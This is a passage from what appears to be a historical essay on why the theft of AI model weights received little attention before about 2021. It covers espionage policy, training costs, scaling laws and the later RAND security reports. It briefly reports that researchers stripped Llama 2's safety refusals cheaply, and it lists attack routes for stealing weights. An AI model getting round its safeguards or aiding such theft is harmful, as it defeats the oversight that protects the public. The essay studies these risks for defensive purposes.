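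Matthew Olsen, who headed the department's National Security Division, ended the initiative in February 2022. He said he had found no sign that prejudice had driven the prosecutions, but that grouping them under one country's name had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China, and was discouraging scientists. Prosecutors would continue to bring espionage cases under a programme that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea, and would consider civil penalties for researchers who failed to disclose information. The House of Representatives voted in 2024 to revive the initiative, but the bill did not become law.

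Supporters of the initiative could point to the FBI's workload. Its director, Christopher Wray, said in 2020 that the bureau was opening a new counterintelligence case related to China about every ten hours, or nearly 900 a year. The gap between that figure and the 77 prosecutions in three years could equally mean that most thefts are hard to prove in court or that most suspicions are unfounded.

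### Would tighter rules lose more than they saved?

Critics of tighter controls argued that the United States led in AI because foreigners wanted to work there. The think tank MacroPolo (2020) traced researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. Of the top researchers, 29% had earned their first degree in China, and more than half of those were working in the United States.

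Brown and Singh estimated that a quarter of graduate students in science and engineering were Chinese citizens, and wrote that nearly all would take their skills home because they had no visas to stay. Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2022) later found that about 90% of Chinese graduates who earned American doctorates in these fields between 2000 and 2015 were still in the United States in 2017. Brown and Singh's prediction was therefore nearly the opposite of what happened with doctoral graduates, who are the most likely to do original AI research. The figure may have fallen since 2017, and it doesn't show how many of those who stayed shared their work with colleagues in China.

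The government's formal policy favored openness. A 1985 directive signed by President Reagan holds that basic research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify whatever it has to keep secret. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, reviewed the matter for the National Science Foundation in 2019. The group recommended keeping the directive and treating undisclosed foreign ties as a breach of research integrity. It also thought the size of the problem was poorly understood.

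Those who wanted tighter protection argued that openness works best if both sides practise it, and that China restricted foreign companies while its own read everything the Americans published. Senate investigators reported in 2019 that some Thousand Talents contracts bound researchers to secrecy and gave Chinese institutions rights to their results, terms that conflict with the free exchange of ideas that universities defend. The 10% who leave may also matter more than their number suggests, if they include the people a Chinese laboratory most wants. Qian Xuesen is an example of how much one engineer can matter, but his case also supports the other side, because the United States sent him away.

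Restrictions by one country may also send the same people elsewhere. *Untangling the Web*, by Imbrie and Fedasiuk, examined 2,500 Chinese doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers abroad who won a Chinese government scholarship between 2014 and 2018. Only 839 were in the United States. No American visa rule would have reached the other two-thirds, so Imbrie and Fedasiuk wanted allies to act together. An association of scholarship winners in Britain had 462 members, a third of whom had gone back to China.

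Even perfect protection of American research would not have stopped China from developing its own technology. Kania (2018), in *China's Threat to American Government and Private Sector Research and Innovation Leadership*, testimony to a House committee, treated the exploitation of American research as the near-term threat and China's own advances as the long-term challenge. The DIUx study gives the example of a supercomputer that China introduced in June 2016. It was the world's fastest and ran on processors that China had designed and made itself. A year earlier, the US government had stopped Intel from selling processors to Chinese supercomputing centres. The Chinese processors must have been in development before the ban, but the ban gave China another reason to use them.

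Much of this dispute would not arise over model weights, because guarding a file that twenty engineers can read does not require turning away foreign students.

### Falling behind and losing control

Brown and Singh called competition with China "a long-term threat rather than a short-term crisis". They feared that many technology transfers over decades would give China a larger economy and a better-armed military. On this view, a single theft is rarely decisive, and a country can make up for it by inventing something new. Yudkowsky, by contrast, feared a single theft during a critical year, which would leave no time to invent anything.

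The two groups would also judge the same theft differently. Suppose a Chinese laboratory steals an advanced model from a less careful American company. By the DIUx report's reasoning, this is a serious loss because the advantage has moved to China. In Yudkowsky's argument, the danger depends mostly on whether anyone who has the system will run it without safeguards, and the less careful company already had it. Now suppose one American start-up steals a model from another and skips the safety tests. The national lead is unchanged, and officials would probably leave the matter to the courts, but Zabel and Muehlhauser would have considered it the kind of theft they were warning about.

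Some writers on defence thought that fear of losing the lead was dangerous. An essay in Foreign Affairs (2019) treated falling behind as a smaller risk than the rush to deploy unsafe systems that would follow if every country believed it was in a race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) repeated the warning that competitors may cut corners on testing, and added that AI could speed up warfare until people lose control of it. These are military versions of the argument in *Racing to the Precipice*. They also apply to alarm about espionage, because a government that believes spies have taken its best work may tell its laboratories to hurry, even if the spies got nothing useful.

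## Why protecting weights stayed a minor theme

The national security commission that wanted to deny China advanced chips had no plan for guarding trained models, and few earlier writers had one either. At least six explanations are possible, and several could be true at once. Each implies something about who would have worried about weights and when, so the dates offer a way to test them.

### Training was cheap until 2020

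Perhaps no model before 2020 was worth stealing, because nobody could do much harm with one and a rival could train its own for little money. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimates training costs by counting only the chips used in the final training run. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, bases its estimates on the prices that cloud companies charge, which are usually higher.

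| Year | Model | Chips only | Cloud prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | GNMT (Google's translation network) | $300,000 | – |
| 2017 | Transformer (the design behind later language models) | – | $930 |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | $1.5 million | – |
| 2018 | BERT, larger version | – | $3,300 |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, larger version | – | $160,000 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | $1.1 million | $4.3 million |
| 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | $3.0 million | $6.4 million |
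| 2022 | PaLM (Google) | $3.2 million | $12.4 million |

The obvious model for 2012 is AlexNet, an image recognition network that helped make graphics chips standard in AI research. Stanford HAI gives no price for it but estimates that it took about a sixteenth of the Transformer's computing. That would cost $60 at the same price per calculation. Going by Epoch AI's trend, chips in 2012 offered perhaps a quarter as much computing per dollar as those in 2017, so $240 is a better guess.

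All these numbers are rough. Epoch AI warns that the true costs could be several times larger or smaller, and cites another estimate of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, based on cloud prices. The figure for BERT looks low, because RoBERTa took about eight times as much computing as BERT but costs nearly fifty times as much in the table.

Replication stopped being cheap with GPT-3, in May 2020. Nine months earlier, two students had rebuilt GPT-2 for about $50,000. GPT-3's final training run cost some 86 times as much at cloud prices, and a rival would also have had to pay for experiments and failed attempts. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a whole project uses 1.2 to 4 times the computing of the final run, which would put GPT-3 at between $5 million and $17 million before salaries.

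Training GPT-3 was expensive for students, universities and small firms, but a government or a company like Google could still afford it easily. Cost became a serious obstacle for large companies only with the next generation of models. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost about $800 million to buy.

The table contains two expensive private models that nobody worried about before 2020, GNMT and AlphaGo Zero. They are weak evidence against this explanation, because a thief could only have used the first to translate text and the second to play Go. They show that high cost was not enough to cause concern without some danger. The period after GPT-3 is a harder test. If low cost had been the main reason for ignoring weights, writers should have turned to them in 2020, but neither the commission's report of March 2021 nor that year's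 study of atomic espionage did so.

The low cost of training models also can't explain why people writing about AGI said nothing about protecting weights. Yudkowsky's 2017 memo was about a machine that could destroy the world. The cost of training a translation network that year didn't affect whether he should list the machine's weights among the things to protect.

### Ideas looked like the prize

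Writers on AGI may have left out weights because they expected AGI to depend on a few discoveries. Plenty of evidence shows that they expected this. Sutskever thought in 2016 that key ideas were missing, Bostrom's small model treated an AI as a list of ideas, and Yudkowsky feared that leaked insights could save a rival 90% of the labour.

Measurements published in January 2020 pointed the other way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, not counting those that only represent words and their positions. They recorded each network's *loss*, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. If a model with *N* weights has enough data and training time,

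loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076.

Doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. A similar formula for computing has an exponent of 0.050, so ten times as much computing, used optimally, lowers the loss by about 11%. These small gains continued steadily over a range of more than a millionfold.

The arrangement of the network's layers mattered much less. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's design, which has 48 narrower layers. By their formula, a developer could make up a 3% difference by using about one and a half times as many weights. Stealing the best arrangement of layers would therefore have saved a rival only that increase in size, while stealing the weights would have saved it the whole training run.

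The formulas are limited evidence about theft. They mostly describe Transformers, so they don't show how much inventing the Transformer was worth. A low loss also doesn't amount to general intelligence. Branwen went further in his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) lists under May 2020. He took GPT-3 as evidence that much larger networks of the same kind might reach general intelligence.

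If the belief in a few insights had kept people from thinking about weights, those who gave up that belief should have started to worry about weights, but at first hardly anyone did. OpenAI says it realised early in 2017 how much computing AGI would need, but its public explanations of GPT-2 and GPT-3 do not mention theft. The 2021 espionage study took the scaling hypothesis seriously and concluded that spying would matter less if the hypothesis was true.

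Even Eckersley and Sandberg were more concerned with stolen computing time, although the brain emulations they wrote about would be files from the start. So many writers had ideas and code in mind because they expected AI to come from a few insights, but dropping that expectation was not enough to turn attention to weights. Somebody also had to notice that the result of all the spending would fit on a disk.

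### Little was secret

For most of the 2010s, laboratories published their best-known models, so there was little to steal, and they remained inclined toward openness even after they stopped. Kaplan and colleagues published their formulas, including the constants, so spying would have revealed little more. As late as 2022, a reader of an online post about AI security asked which secrets would be worth keeping, since outsiders had soon built their own versions of OpenAI's systems.

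By 2021, many models were private. Stanford HAI counts 27 *foundation models* (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) from that year. Developers released the weights of 9, gave outsiders limited access to 8 and kept 10 entirely to themselves. Two-thirds of the models therefore had unreleased weights that someone could have stolen.

People began to take the theft of weights seriously between 2021 and 2023, when, by this count, the share of models that were open rose from a third to 66%. That seems to contradict the explanation that openness kept concern about theft low. But the overall share matters less than whether the best models were open, because those are the ones a thief wants. OpenAI offered GPT-4 only as a service.

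Companies that kept their models private did think about theft, as Microsoft learned from interviews in 2020, but their worry was about harm to their business. The publishing norm seems to explain why academics, and the risk writers who read their papers, paid little attention to theft. It explains much less about OpenAI after the company decided to keep GPT-3's weights private.

### Pessimism about alignment

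To *align* an AI is to make it pursue what its designers intend. If nobody can align an AGI, it will cause the same disaster whether its builder or a thief runs it, so it matters less who has it. Suppose a careful project has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe and a thief has a 90% chance. A theft that lets the thief go first adds 30 percentage points of risk. If the chances are instead 98% and 99%, the theft adds one point, and anyone who believes those numbers should put alignment research before security.

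Yudkowsky's work is strong evidence against this explanation. He was among the best-known pessimists about alignment, yet he wrote the strictest security requirements of the period, to protect a year of safety work. Musk and Altman were more hopeful in 2015 and wanted OpenAI to share its work. Theft worried people most if they thought an AGI could be made safe but that doing so would take time.

None of the writers in the earlier cases gave hopelessness as a reason to ignore theft. A weaker version of the explanation, that alignment research took priority, is harder to rule out. But Open Philanthropy's unsuccessful search for a security expert shows that at least some money was available for security work.

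### Worry in private

People may have worried about theft without publishing their concerns. Yudkowsky's memo stayed private until 2022, and Zabel and Muehlhauser reported in 2019 that specialists commonly worried about theft.

Private papers that showed no concern about theft would count against this explanation. The emails between OpenAI's founders, which never mention thieves, are a small example. But lawyers selected them for other purposes, and most date from when OpenAI had little to steal.

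The known private worries about theft weren't specifically about weights. Yudkowsky wrote about protecting code, and Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote about "intellectual property", which covers weights but doesn't single them out. Private discussion can therefore explain why theft looks like a smaller subject than it was, but not why weights were such a small part of it, unless more specific papers turn up.

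### Too few security specialists

Security professionals usually begin by listing what an intruder could take, where it is and who can reach it. For an AI system, that list would very likely include the weights. Philosophers and machine learning researchers had no such routine, and in 2019 the field of catastrophic risk had work for only a few security experts.

Many security experts studied AI, but their research on model stealing was mostly about extraction, which means copying a model through its answers, rather than theft of the file containing its weights. This may have been because extraction was a new problem that they could publish papers about, while stealing a file from a server was an old one. Microsoft and MITRE did include ordinary break-ins in their 2020 catalogue of attacks, but they were thinking of commercial products.

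Very few people both understood security and worried about AGI, although enough people did one or the other. This would explain why writing on the subject changed soon after AI companies began to build security teams. The change could also have led companies to build those teams, since companies hire security staff once they have something valuable to protect.

Before 2020, writers said little about protecting weights mainly because training was cheap and they expected advanced AI to come from a few insights. The most likely reason this lasted another two years is that few people had both kinds of knowledge, although no document confirms it.

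### From weights back to ideas

A member of the security team at the AI company Anthropic and a governance researcher wrote the 2022 post that prompted the question about secrets. They expected states to hack companies working towards AGI, and suggested that a government might steal a language model like GPT-3 to produce propaganda. They also described routes for an attack, including every developer's laptop, the cloud provider, outside software and staff who could be tricked. One commenter still used the older vocabulary, doubting that any laboratory could stop the strongest states from taking its "source code".

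In 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA. Within a couple of weeks, someone posted them online for anyone to download. In *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, Ladish, who had helped build Anthropic's security team, told Filan that this was predictable once thousands of people had access.

Ladish's organisation, Palisade Research, then worked on Llama 2, a successor that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. The largest version cost $3.9 million to train, by Stanford HAI's estimate, and his team removed its refusals for less than a couple of hundred dollars. In arguing for secrecy, Yudkowsky had assumed that a thief could strip out an AI's safeguards, which turned out to be cheap to do with language models.

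RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, focused on protecting the weights file itself. It set out five levels of security to match five levels of attacker, so that a company could work out what it would need to stop a particular kind of thief.

Two years later, RAND returned to the older worry in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which applies the same method to ideas about how to build and train models. These ideas were still worth stealing after scaling had made weights valuable. The report cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who obtains two years of a leader's unpublished ideas could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing otherwise needed.

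Ideas are also harder to guard than a file on a few secured servers, because the same idea may be in code, documents, messages and many employees' heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain them. Their main remedy is to divide information so that few people know all of it, as Yudkowsky had recommended in 2017. The two highest levels call for isolated and shielded facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. These rules would restrict so much of a researcher's ordinary work that a laboratory might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its ideas.
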